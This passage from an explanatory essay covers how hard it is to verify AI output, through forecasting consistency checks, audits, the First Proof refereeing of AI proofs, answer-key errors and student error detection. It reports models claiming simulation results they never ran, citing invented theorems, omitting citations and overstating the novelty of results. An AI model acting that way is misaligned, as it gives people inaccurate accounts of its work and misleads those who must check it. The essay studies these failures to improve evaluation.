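If the chatbot had answered 95% and 5% when the correct chance of opening was 20%, it would have passed the test even though both answers were off by 75 percentage points. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out that a system can pass several checks by answering 50% to every question.

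Violations therefore set a minimum error rate but not a maximum. If 30 out of 100 separate pairs of answers break a relation, at least 30 of the 200 answers are wrong, but all 200 could be wrong even if no pair breaks one.

More consistent forecasters might still be more accurate in practice. Paleka and colleagues tested a range of forecasters on ten relations, using questions that had already been resolved, and compared the size of each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, which is lower for more accurate forecasts. Over all ten relations, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. It was highest for the rule that the chance of P times the chance of Q given P must equal the chance of both. For the negation rule, it ranged from −0.36 to 0.67, so on some questions the forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate.

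The overall correlation between consistency and accuracy probably exists partly because better models do better on both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to obey a relation, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, got a similar result with GPT-5.1 and web search. Adjusting its forecasts mathematically removed every inconsistency but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Having an untrained language model reconcile the forecasts also removed every inconsistency, but made the score 4.0% worse. Training a small model to weigh the reasoning behind each forecast worked best, improving the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the gain was only 2.7%, so most of the improvement came from using the evidence better.

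### Planted questions

To estimate how often a system is right, a tester needs at least some known answers. The tester can use planted questions, whose answers the tester knows but the system doesn't. For example, a laboratory could use its unpublished results, and a company could use old decisions whose outcomes never became public.

A tester can also invent the facts. Filbry and colleagues generated worlds with made-up protein classes and random rules for how each class behaves in experiments. The model saw the rules and some results, then had to work out how likely each class was. No training text could contain the answer, but the researchers could calculate it exactly in the simple worlds and estimate it closely by simulation in the hard ones.

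With reasoning on, newer models got almost exactly the right probabilities in the simple worlds. In the hard worlds, Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly with reasoning alone. Models identified that the problem needed a simulation, but sometimes reported invented results without running one. When Filbry and colleagues let Gemini run Python code, it did about as well as their own simulation. A tester who used only simple worlds, or who allowed code in the test but not in real use, would have badly overestimated Gemini's reliability.

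Planted questions must therefore match the real ones in subject and difficulty, and the system must have the same tools for both. Suppose a system gets 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right. It will score 82.5% on a test with equal numbers of each, but only 75% on the real questions if 80% of them are hard (0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70%). The tester can correct for this by reweighting the results if the mix of real questions is known, but not if the real questions are harder than any in the test.

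The system also shouldn't be able to distinguish the planted questions from the rest, since it might answer them differently. A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a system gets 36 out of 40 planted questions right, its true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be from about 76% to 97%.

### Random audits

An audit uses real questions, so the tester doesn't have to imitate them. The tester draws a random sample of answers and has experts examine each one as thoroughly as they can, which might take days per answer.

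If a system's error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 5%, the chance of finding none in 60 checks is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So a tester who finds no errors in 60 checks can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. When no errors are found, this upper bound is roughly 3/n, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. A single error among the 60 raises the bound to nearly 8%.

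This calculation assumes the auditors recognise every error they examine. If they catch only 39%, as the programmers did with silent defects, 60 clean checks show only that the error rate is below about 12% (4.9% / 0.39).

It also assumes that the checks are independent. Suppose the 60 answers come from six reports of ten answers each, and every answer in a report depends on one table that the model either read correctly or didn't. The audit contains only six independent checks, and the upper bound is 39%. *Imitation Holds a Key to Evolution* (2026) gives a similar warning about AI agents that keep a procedure after it passes a few tests. The error probabilities can't be multiplied together if the tests are related or were chosen in light of earlier results.

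The result applies only to the pool the tester sampled from, so a new version of the model or a new kind of question requires a new audit. The tester must also keep every answer in the sample, including those that seem too hard to judge, because those may be wrong more often.

Audits often miss rare but serious errors. Leela's ratings changed by more than 0.5 on 0.09% of the turned or reflected positions, so a random sample of 60 would have had only about a 5% chance of including such a position. A deliberate search for inconsistencies is better at finding these cases, although it can't show how common they are in ordinary use.

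### Delayed scoring

No expert can fully check a forecast before the event, but the tester can save the forecast with a date and score it once the outcome is known.

Yuan and colleagues tested their method on 1,587 questions published between 10 May and 5 July 2026. The model they had trained was released before then, so it couldn't have learned the outcomes in training. They also limited the forecaster's web search to news published before each question. Without these precautions, a system can appear to predict an event that it has read about. Testing models on old questions is quicker, but Paleka and colleagues note that it is hard to do safely without knowing what was in the training data.

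Scoring forecasts too early can easily bias the results. Suppose a system gives each of 100 unrelated events a 30% chance of happening by December, and 30 of them do happen, 18 by the end of June. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But at the end of June, only the 18 events that have happened have a known outcome, because the others could still happen before the deadline. Scoring only those 18 would suggest that events given a 30% chance happen every time. The tester can avoid this bias by waiting until the deadline to score all 100 forecasts.

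A hundred forecasts give only a rough measure of calibration. If a perfectly calibrated system gives each of 100 independent events a 70% chance, usually between 61 and 79 of them will happen. The range is wider if many of the forecasts depend on the same election.

Short-term results may not carry over to long-term questions. A system that forecasts next month's inflation well may rely on recent data that is little help in predicting inflation in ten years. Paleka and colleagues built a set of 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so testers can measure violations now, before the answers are known, and later check whether the more consistent systems were also more accurate.

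### Scoring guides for open-ended work

Some work never has an outcome that shows whether it was right. To score a legal memo or a piece of advice, experts can write a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain and how much each item counts. If two experts often disagree when using the same rubric, a score from one of them means little.

Researchers usually measure this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, as the earlier measure of similarity between models does. If two experts each mark half of the items as met and agree on 80% of them, kappa is 0.6.

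Recent studies have found similar levels of agreement. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two experts marked answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, item by item, and agreed with a kappa of 0.59. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) reports 0.45 to 0.64 for experts who rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management, even after several rounds of practice applying the same standards.

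Agreement also varies within a single guide. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from chatbots. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the user, 0.69 on how much it offered a new way of seeing the problem, and only 0.40 on how much it endorsed the user's view. The last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

Averaging several readers makes a score more stable. If r is the reliability of one reader's score, the reliability of the average of k readers is

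kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a study of Korean writing, reports that averaging three readers' scores for organisation raised reliability from 0.62 to 0.83, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. For creativity and natural phrasing, agreement was low even after averaging. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the readers share, such as a preference for long answers.

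Model graders often agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *PRBench*, for example, the kappa between o4-mini and the experts was 0.60. Using model graders makes it cheaper to score thousands of answers, but their agreement with experts doesn't show that the scores are right. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which tested models as replacements for human raters of student answers, says that it measured agreement, not correctness.

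A scoring guide also covers only what its writers can put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared 28 kinds of task, including code, mathematics and humour. Where people's shared preferences were harder to express, fewer of them could be turned into automated checks (a rank correlation of 0.63). Some of that correlation is automatic, because the study counted the checkable part as a subset of the part people could express. Still, a scoring guide is likely to leave out the most on tasks that are hard to check with a program, which are the ones that most need a guide.

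### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Planted questions, audits and delayed scoring all produce results only for questions that someone managed to score. Those questions aren't a random sample of what people ask. For example, *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing AI tests, advises rejecting any task with subjective grading, such as making a game more fun.

Even in programming, passing automated tests doesn't always mean the work is good. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of work by the nonprofit evaluator METR, says that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in a well-known benchmark. The code broke the projects' conventions or fell short in other ways the tests didn't measure.

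METR has since tried tasks that depend more on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as evidence that models are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

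*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models should manage, according to benchmark trends, with the length that OpenAI and Google report from work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough because the companies and the benchmark measure task length differently, but those differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

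The main opposing argument is from Todd (2026), who writes in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that people confuse AI being worse at something with AI not improving at it. One test compares models' ratings of more than a thousand conceptual arguments with experts' ratings. If the trend since 2023 continued, models would match experts on this test in the first half of 2028. GPT-5.4 completed none of a set of realistic legal tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd estimates that models are a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify.

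Todd's evidence is good reason to expect progress on such tasks, and it is compatible with METR's results. But a two-year lag would mean that a system's score on checkable tasks overstates how good it is today at tasks that are harder to check. Todd's benchmark results come from tasks that someone found a way to score. For other work, Todd relies partly on impressions, such as the hedge fund chief Ken Griffin's remark that AI agents now do in hours or days financial work that used to take weeks or months. The remark doesn't show how often the work is right.

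Training experiments give mixed evidence on whether success on easy questions carries over to hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites one study in which training on easy examples prepared models for hard questions almost as well as training on hard examples did, and others in which hard examples worked much better. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual test sets make these methods look too good, partly because they contain only questions to which the model can give a well-defined answer. When the researchers built data sets without such advantages, no method did reliably well.

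A developer could rely more confidently on checkable tasks after showing that performance on them predicts performance on uncheckable ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One is to understand generalisation in models well enough to predict it, which nobody can yet do reliably. The other is to get better at evaluating the uncheckable tasks, so that results on the two kinds of task can be compared.

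A tester can take a few dozen tasks that are expensive to judge, have several experts examine each answer in depth, and see whether the systems that do best on checkable tasks also do best on these. Even if they do, the tester still has to assume that the results carry over to tasks that nobody can score. The cost also rises as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

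## What this means for research

Research depends on people with the time and knowledge to check one another's results. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that refereeing a mathematical proof typically takes six months or more. An AI system can now write one in under an hour. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not yet published, provides the best record of the effects of this gap.

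### Proofs that were hard to grade

In February 2026, the First Proof team posted ten lemmas, which are smaller results used to prove a larger theorem, and gave everyone a week to prove them. OpenAI and Google posted attempts at all ten. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google's appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of Google's.

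OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* describes a proof that OpenAI was confident in until experts found it incorrect.

Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that First Proof's organisers had only a message board, with no formal grading process, and found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that models overstate a published result they cite, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, added that nobody who understood the terms would make such mistakes. A referee who checks the places where people usually go wrong may therefore miss them.

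### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

For the second batch, in June 2026, the team ran the tests itself and recruited 30 expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results in detail. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from different fields, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Four AI systems had 24 hours to solve all ten without human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The others were harnesses, meaning software that calls one or more models many times and has them check and improve the work.

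The referees met at Harvard for two days. They saw each solution under a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and two or three of them judged each one. The editors then combined their reports into a single verdict:

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
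| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

*Counted from the published verdicts. An error in OpenAI's service stopped ProofCouncil from answering one problem, and Momus also had technical faults.*

The top two grades counted as a pass. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. One of the flawless proofs used a new approach that impressed the referees.

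A solution with an error needed minor rather than major revisions if the referee judged that a competent mathematician could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to review the fix. A correct and comprehensible proof received at least that grade, however bad its writing or citations were. A pass therefore meant that the mathematics was right or easy to correct, not that a journal would have accepted the paper.

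Even experts in the same room disagreed about some grades. On ProofCouncil's solution to the first problem, one referee wanted minor revisions and another found it essentially flawless. Its solution to the eighth problem relied on a claim that the cited papers did not contain. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, then debated whether the solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection. The editors rejected it. One referee also placed ChatGPT's solution to the tenth problem between major revisions and rejection. The disagreements the editors describe were mostly about how good a passing proof was or how bad a failing one was, although Howlett reports that some answers fell close to the pass mark.

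### Where the proofs went wrong

The referees repeatedly found that the solutions handled routine steps in meticulous detail and rushed through the hardest ones, often with a citation or an appeal to "standard arguments". The clearest case is ChatGPT's solution to a geometry problem contributed by Larry Guth of MIT. It attributed a theorem to one of Guth's earlier papers and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. The paper exists but contains no such theorem, and the invented theorem was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove.

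On a probability problem, Moonshot and ChatGPT relied on the same two kinds of lemma and credited them to sources that did not contain them. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of Moonshot's lemmas. Both systems run on GPT-5.5 Pro, so someone who compared their answers would have seen two proofs that appeared independent but had the same structure and the same gap.

Some errors took expertise to find. In a problem about random processes, ChatGPT cited a result as if it held everywhere, but it holds only almost everywhere, meaning it can fail on a set of measure zero. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in that difference. Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a non-expert would struggle to pinpoint the mistake.

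Other checks took a minute. Momus wrote down two inequalities about four-dimensional boxes, and a referee asked what happens if every edge becomes c times as long. The left side of each inequality grows by a factor of c⁴ and the right side by c⁵, so the inequalities can't hold at every size. This is the same kind of test as checking the units in a formula.

A few rejected solutions included an admission that they were incomplete. These took the referees much less effort to check than those presented as full proofs, because nobody had to search for the gap. For the rest, the pattern of errors suggests that a referee with an hour to spare should start with the step described as standard, or the one that rests on a single citation, and open the cited paper.

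### What the checking cost

Thirty referees working for two days makes roughly 60 days of expert time, or a day and a half for each of the 39 solutions, not counting the editors' work. ChatGPT produced nine of its ten solutions in 5.8 hours. Lauren Williams, another of the organisers, told Howlett that grading an AI solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

Correct proofs could be as laborious to check as wrong ones. Moskowitz reports that some were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. ProofCouncil's solution to the tenth problem had the right approach but serious gaps, and one referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite it.

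In the third batch, in October, wrong answers counted against the systems as well. A solution could score anywhere from −1 to 1 for correctness, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored 0. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, points out that this scoring takes into account the burden of reading an incorrect proof. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting is worthwhile only when the answer has more than a 50% chance of being right. Anthropic's system, Siege, withheld five of its ten answers and got three of the other five right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

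The best systems had also improved. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 and solved none. Both the problems and the scoring had changed since the second batch, so the two sets of results can't be combined. The writing was still weak, even in the best system. Referees gave a third of ProofCouncil's responses a negative average score for exposition.

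### Hundreds of results at once

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 cover 372 open problems. Refereeing them at a day and a half each would take about 1,100 expert-days. The true figure would be much higher, because First Proof limited solutions to 12 pages and one of OpenAI's papers is 199 pages long.

A day later, the company withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. When results are released together and build on each other, one mistake can invalidate several papers, and a referee who reads only one of them may miss it. The release also includes a proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation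 has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results from the release.

In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 further repairs by 10 October, which they regard as normal for research at this level. They report that 42% of the results came with a complete formal proof in Lean. For those results, people mainly have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem.

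A proof can pass a Lean check before anyone understands it. One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. It had a Lean certificate, but the day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper unclear and complained that it named earlier works without discussing them.

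The gap between what AI can produce and what people can check widened in November. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the Lean proof of the hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish it.

### Two announcements about Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind hundreds of open problems, and AI companies like to test their models on them. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published, and the executive deleted the post.

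The error was the claim that those solutions were new, not the mathematics in them. Exposing it took someone who knew the site and the literature, because checking the proofs line by line would not have revealed it. GPT-5 was still useful, since finding an obscure paper can save a researcher months.

OpenAI handled its next major Erdős result differently. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum number grows only slightly faster than n, with an exponent that approaches 1 as n grows. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above 0. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

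According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians before the announcement, and they wrote a 19-page companion paper. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The companion paper may matter as much as the verification, because in it people who understood the argument explain it to other mathematicians. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the disproof has already inspired further work.

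Nine experts for one theorem is a generous allowance. The same arrangement for 372 problems would need more than 3,000 expert reviews.

### When the answer key is wrong

Researchers also depend on benchmarks to decide which models to trust, and the experts who write the answer keys make mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions conflicted with published evidence. The exam's developers later reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health themselves and put the figure at about 18%. Part of the reason is that the questions are so hard that few people could check the answers when the developers collected them.

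Suppose 20 of 100 answers in a key are wrong. A model that knew everything would score 80. The errors also compress differences, because a model can show its superiority only on the other 80 questions. They can even reverse a ranking:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 questions with a correct key | 70 | 64 |
| Matches the key on the 20 questions with a wrong key | 2 | 10 |
| Score | 72 | 74 |

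Model A answers more questions correctly, but Model B reproduces more of the answer key's mistakes. This can happen when a wrong answer comes from a common misconception or when the key has leaked into the training data. A score above 80 would be a warning sign, because a model could reach it only by reproducing some of the key's errors.

Even many errors in an answer key matter little while models score 10%, because nearly all of the answers marked wrong really are wrong. The errors matter a great deal once models approach the highest score the key allows. At that point, the questions that most need an expert's review are those on which the best models agree with each other but disagree with the key.

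### When models match their graders

METR faces a related problem in testing AI agents. In its November 2026 report, Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best public models succeed half of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. METR can measure this because a program can check the answers to those tasks. For tasks that need human judgement, the graders' errors start to limit what a test can show.

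Suppose a grader is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, and that the grader's errors and the model's are independent. A model that is also right 90% of the time will agree with the grader on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of the questions. A model that is right 99% of the time will agree on

0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 89%

The second model makes a tenth as many errors as the first, but scores only 7 points higher. When the second model disagrees with the grader, the grader is wrong 11 times out of 12. Training the model to agree with the grader would therefore make it worse.

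Better grading is possible but slow. A tester can give experts more time, have several of them argue over each disagreement, or instead measure an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, such as how fast a program runs. Peer reviewers may also be less reliable than the system that wrote the paper. They can still catch real errors, but an objection they can't support with a counterexample or a source deserves less weight than it used to.

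### Missing and invented references

Some errors that reviewers miss take no expertise to find. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported about 100 invented references in 51 of the 4,841 papers it had scanned from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. That is about 1% of the papers, all of which had passed peer review. An invented reference shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked it up, though it doesn't prove that the paper's results are wrong.

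First Proof's referees found problems with references in more than half of the 39 solutions in the second batch, most often a missing citation. On a geometry problem, three systems adapted a published proof by Richard Schwartz, in places line by line and with the same letters labelling the diagrams. Two never cited the paper, and the third cited it only as background for another part. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the models also invented references despite instructions to check.

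A missing citation denies Schwartz credit and makes a proof harder to check. A referee who knows that an argument follows a published one can compare the two and concentrate on the differences. Without the citation, the referee has to verify the whole argument.

Citations are getting better. In the third batch, referees judged them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil uses Astra as one of its models, so more checking before submission can fix at least part of the problem.

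### What one conference changed

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

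The limit on submissions protects the reviewers' time, and publication under the authors' names makes a careless paper embarrassing. The video tests whether anyone on the paper understands it, which a correct proof no longer shows. This test is weak, because an author can rehearse an explanation that a chatbot wrote. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, but live questioning would take more of the reviewers' time.

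Submissions have risen despite the rules. The two previous STOC conferences each drew about 800, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the limit.

This affects hiring too, because a long list of publications no longer shows much about the person who wrote them. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), Lance Fortnow describes a proposal by theory faculty that hiring committees consider any of a candidate's works from before July 2026 but at most three later ones, and test how well the candidate understands them.

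### Human checkpoints in social science

Lean has no equivalent outside mathematics, and a study can go wrong long before anyone writes it up. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested whether a few well-placed human decisions make AI-assisted social science more reliable. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out 280 complete research projects, 200 of them in the main experiment, using four large datasets.

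In half of those 200 projects, AI agents did everything, from choosing the question to writing the paper. In the other half, fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the strategy for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish. The person approved the question and the strategy before seeing any results, so nobody could choose them to suit a striking finding. Three experts then assessed every project.

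| Share of projects | Fixed code and human approval | AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Question answerable with the data | 83% | 37% |
| Credible causal strategy | 65% | 31% |
| Text consistent with the results | 78% | 29% |
| Critical failure | 16% | 72% |

The last row is easy to misread. The 16% can't be the share of supervised projects with any serious flaw, because 35% had no credible causal strategy. The approvers could stop bad projects, and the failure rate probably leaves out some that they stopped. On causal strategy alone, the safeguards cut the failure rate from 69% to 35%, a large improvement but far from what the headline suggests.

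Many of the remaining failures came from data that could not support the causal claim, a problem that correct code cannot fix. For example, a survey may show that people who retire early are less healthy without showing whether retirement harmed their health or poor health made them retire.

The safeguards made the most difference on a register of households from Qing-dynasty China, where critical failures fell from 88% to 16%. A PubMed search returned only two results for that dataset, compared with more than 18,000 for the UK Biobank, so the model had probably seen little about it in training. With 25 projects per group, the result is only suggestive. A further 80 projects suggested that the fixed code and the human approvals each helped on its own.

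Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long the approvers spent on each decision. Their experiment shows that requiring human approval at three points can prevent a lot of bad research, but it does not show whether people would have enough time to do this if every laboratory produced papers at this rate.

### Whether machines can relieve the referees

Optimists expect machines to take over most of the checking. Formal proof already makes this possible for a growing share of mathematics, and ordinary reviewer models can help with the rest. *SnapJudge* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the severity of problems in proofs from withdrawn conference submissions. In pairs made up of one proof in which human reviewers had found a flaw and one they had described as correct, the flawed proof got the worse rating 81% of the time. An editor could use such ratings to decide which papers to send to the most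 careful referees.

AI reviewers are not good enough to replace human referees. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes an AI system that took the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Two separate model-based evaluations gave credit to its proofs for the third and sixth problems, but the official graders gave each proof only one point out of seven. Litvak also noticed that the AI systems that caught the most planted errors in psychology papers generally raised more issues overall, which gives people more to read.

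Tests of automated reviewers can also make reviewing look easier than it is. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test from First Proof's second batch, but dropped one system's error-filled solutions and every solution on which the referees disagreed. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it removes the disputed proofs, which are the ones editors most want help with. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* used three models to decide whether each review had found a planted error. All three agreed in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions, which shows that the procedure is consistent. It is weaker evidence that the decisions were right, because different models share many errors.

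Sceptics argue that referees have always done more than check correctness. A referee also judges whether a result is interesting and explains what it means. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Nikhil Srivastava, another First Proof organiser, told Moskowitz about a colleague who had used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months, one of which was really good; someone had to read the other 99 to find it. OpenAI's release covered 90 of the "top 500" open problems, but Leech and colleagues point out that AI had produced that ranking.

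Litt, whose complaint about buried mistakes appeared earlier, is cheerful about this division of labour. In an essay that Scientific American describes, he imagines a library of every possible proof. Mathematicians there could prove nothing new but would still be excited to explore it, because a mathematician's job is to understand things.

The two views are compatible, and the evidence supports much of each. In mathematics, machines are likely to take over line-by-line checking first, because Lean can settle whether each step is correct and referees don't enjoy the work. That would free experts to confirm formal statements, work out why a proof succeeds and decide which results deserve attention. In fields that rely on data, people still have to judge whether a study could answer its question at all. This is slow, and they will soon have more studies to judge.

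### What a paper should disclose

Readers can share the work of checking only if the authors give them enough to check. First Proof asked participants in its informal follow-up experiment for a complete transcript of their exchanges with the models and a record of the resources used. For the third batch, First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) publishes the code, the logs and the referee reports as well. OpenAI's October release was much less open, with prompts for only ten of the proofs. These disclosures would cover most of what a reader needs:

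| What to disclose | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| The models, versions, settings and dates | Whether known faults of those models apply |
| The prompts and full transcript | How much people guided the work |
| Every problem or analysis attempted, including failures | How selective the published results are |
| The exact theorem or page behind each important citation | Whether the source contains the claim |
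| The data and the code that produced each number | Whether rerunning the analysis gives the same result |
| For a formal proof, the name and file of the main theorem and the axioms used | Whether the formal statement matches the paper |
| Who or what checked each part, and how | How much weight a pass deserves |

Authors are most likely to leave out the failed attempts. Suppose a system tries 4,000 problems and solves 360 of them, and its internal check passes every right solution and 1% of the 3,640 wrong ones. The published results would include 360 right solutions and about 36 wrong ones, so one in 11 would be wrong. If the system had solved the same 360 after trying only 400 problems, the check would pass fewer than one wrong solution on average. The check is equally accurate in both cases, but a reader can't tell the two cases apart without the number of attempts. Readers have the same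 problem when a social scientist's AI agent runs a thousand versions of an analysis and reports one.

The list of checks should identify who or what did each one. OpenAI's ten results from August 2026 set a useful example, according to noze. A file in the release lists each of the twelve main theorems, where to find it and which axioms it uses, so a reader can inspect twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file also gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that no independent mathematician had yet vouched for the work. An author in any field can do the same by marking each main claim as checked by a person, by a program, only by a model, or not at all.

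## What this means for education

People usually ask a chatbot to explain something because they don't know it yet. First Proof's referees could spot an invented theorem because they knew the field. A student has much less knowledge to check an answer against, and a wrong answer that matches the student's misconception will look right.

### How many errors students notice

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make certain factual errors. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) gives the details. The 177 participants worked through practice problems with the chatbot, an online textbook and a search engine. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and correct reports earned a small bonus, but participants still had only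 about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none.

Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This is reasonable for experts, but beginners will rarely notice a conflict. Errors lowered practice scores most among people who knew least about statistics. People who trusted the chatbot less reported more errors, while non-native English speakers and people new to chatbots reported fewer. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

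Students find more errors when they know an answer contains some. Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, put faulty ChatGPT answers into a power engineering course's exams and asked students to find and correct the errors. In 2023, GPT-4's answer contained nearly a dozen errors, many of them obvious, and 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all of them. In 2025, the answer from the newer model o1 contained three errors. Only 11 of 30 students found all three, and 7 found none.

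The task was to choose components that would minimize a circuit's worst mismatch over a range of loads. The main error in o1's answer was to make the match perfect at both ends of the range, which left a mismatch of 48 units in the middle. Moving the two perfect points inwards would have halved the worst mismatch to 24. The arithmetic was mostly right, so redoing it would not have exposed the mistake. One student solved the problem before reading ChatGPT's answer, got the same wrong result, and didn't know how to proceed.

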